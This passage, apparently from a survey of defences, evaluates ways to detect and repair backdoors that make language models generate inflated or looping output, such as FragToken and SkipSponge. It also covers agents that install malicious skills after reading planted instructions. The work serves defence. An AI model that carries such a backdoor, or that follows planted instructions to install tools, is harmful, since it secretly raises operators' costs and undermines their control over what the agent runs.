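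The averages cover ten poisoned models in each setting and appear to include models that the detector missed, which a defender would have no reason to repair. In one test with Gemma3-1B, the detector flagged eight of the ten models, and the average after repair was 113%. If the two missed models had stayed at their original level of about 671%, the average would have been about 225%.

Li and colleagues report no repair results for the backdoor that reacts to an everyday request for brevity. Honest users are most likely to set off this backdoor, and the search recovered its trigger less reliably. They also give no quality scores for the repaired models, so the repair could have made the summaries worse. They call the defence inexpensive, but while the fine-tuning takes little compute, the search before it is long.

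This method can't repair an always-on change such as FragToken, because there is no trigger to find. A customer could instead fine-tune the model on ordinary text with the canonical splits, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to choose tokens it has already used. Operators can change this common setting without retraining, and it is an obvious thing to try against loops. It also reduces FragToken's effect, probably because single letters and short fragments recur more often than whole words.

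Penalizing repeated tokens reduces accuracy far too much. With a penalty of 1.4, the inflation ratio of Wang and colleagues' attacked Llama-3.1-8B fell from 2.46 to 1.55, so an operator would still pay for about half again as many tokens as the text needs. The attacked model's average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 51.9%. The same setting reduced the original model's accuracy from 81.9% to 54.9%, so most of the loss comes from the penalty itself. Good answers also repeat tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation.

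Zhang and colleagues suggest in their survey that changes during generation, like this one, reduce loops immediately, while changes to training may have longer-lasting effects. One method they describe, Repetition Dropout, randomly blocks a model's attention to repeated words during training. It might make a model less prone to loops in general, but it wouldn't necessarily remove a backdoor that an attacker has trained in.

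### Checking where data, weights and tools come from

A customer can avoid some repairs by checking model weights and datasets before using them. The basic check is to compute a file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash given by the original publisher. If the two match, the customer has the same file. This check would expose a well-known model that someone had altered with the Deadlock Attack or SkipSponge and uploaded again under the original name. It would also catch changes to a dataset whose web addresses had passed to a new owner, if the publisher had recorded hashes of the original contents.

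A matching hash doesn't show that the publisher is honest, since the contractor in the FragToken scenario delivers exactly the file it meant to. An attacker can also present an altered model as an improved version, so that the customer expects it to differ from the original. With a record of who trained the model, from which starting point and on which data, the customer would at least know whom to question and which clean model to compare it with.

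Tools and skills need similar checks. Dong, Lu and colleagues describe the origin of a skill as an important trust boundary. They list several ways a malicious skill could arrive, including a public registry, a compromised component of an honest skill, and an agent that writes and installs the skill itself after reading planted instructions. Vetting publishers in a registry would help with the first route but not the last. A single check at installation isn't enough for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because its owner can change what the agent reads at any time. Zhou and colleagues mention controls on the origin of tools as a possible protection but didn't test any.

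### Testing cost before accepting a model

Cinà and colleagues sensibly recommend that customers check energy use as well as accuracy, but customers who do so can still miss a weaker version of the attack. On CIFAR10, this version raised VGG16's energy ratio from 0.689 to 0.811, an 18% increase in energy use, while accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2%. A customer who required at least 88% accuracy and a ratio of at most 0.85 would accept that model.

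A comparison with a similar clean model works better than a fixed ceiling. The customer would run the same tasks on both models, with the same hardware and settings, and record accuracy, tokens, time and, where possible, energy. For a fine-tuned language model, the obvious comparison is the model the contractor started from. Honest fine-tuning can change the length of answers, so a difference in length alone is weak evidence of an attack. The inflation ratio is better evidence, because it stayed at 1.00 when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on the same answers with normal token splits. A ratio of 2 would therefore be hard to explain as a result of honest fine-tuning.

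The customer also has to test with a high output limit, because a model that never stops and one that writes slightly too much can both reach a low limit and look the same. The tests should include the kinds of request that attackers have used successfully, such as repeating and counting, and many ordinary ways of asking for a short answer. These tests might reveal the length backdoor that honest users set off, but they would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. To find that, the customer would need trigger inversion, which currently works best for summarisation.

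After accepting the model, a company can continue the comparison by sending it a small share of real traffic and the rest to the old model. If the company assigns requests at random, shifts in traffic affect both models equally, so they can't account for a difference in cost between the models. If the new model gets 5% of traffic, an always-on change that doubled the cost of its requests would raise the total bill by only 5% during the trial.
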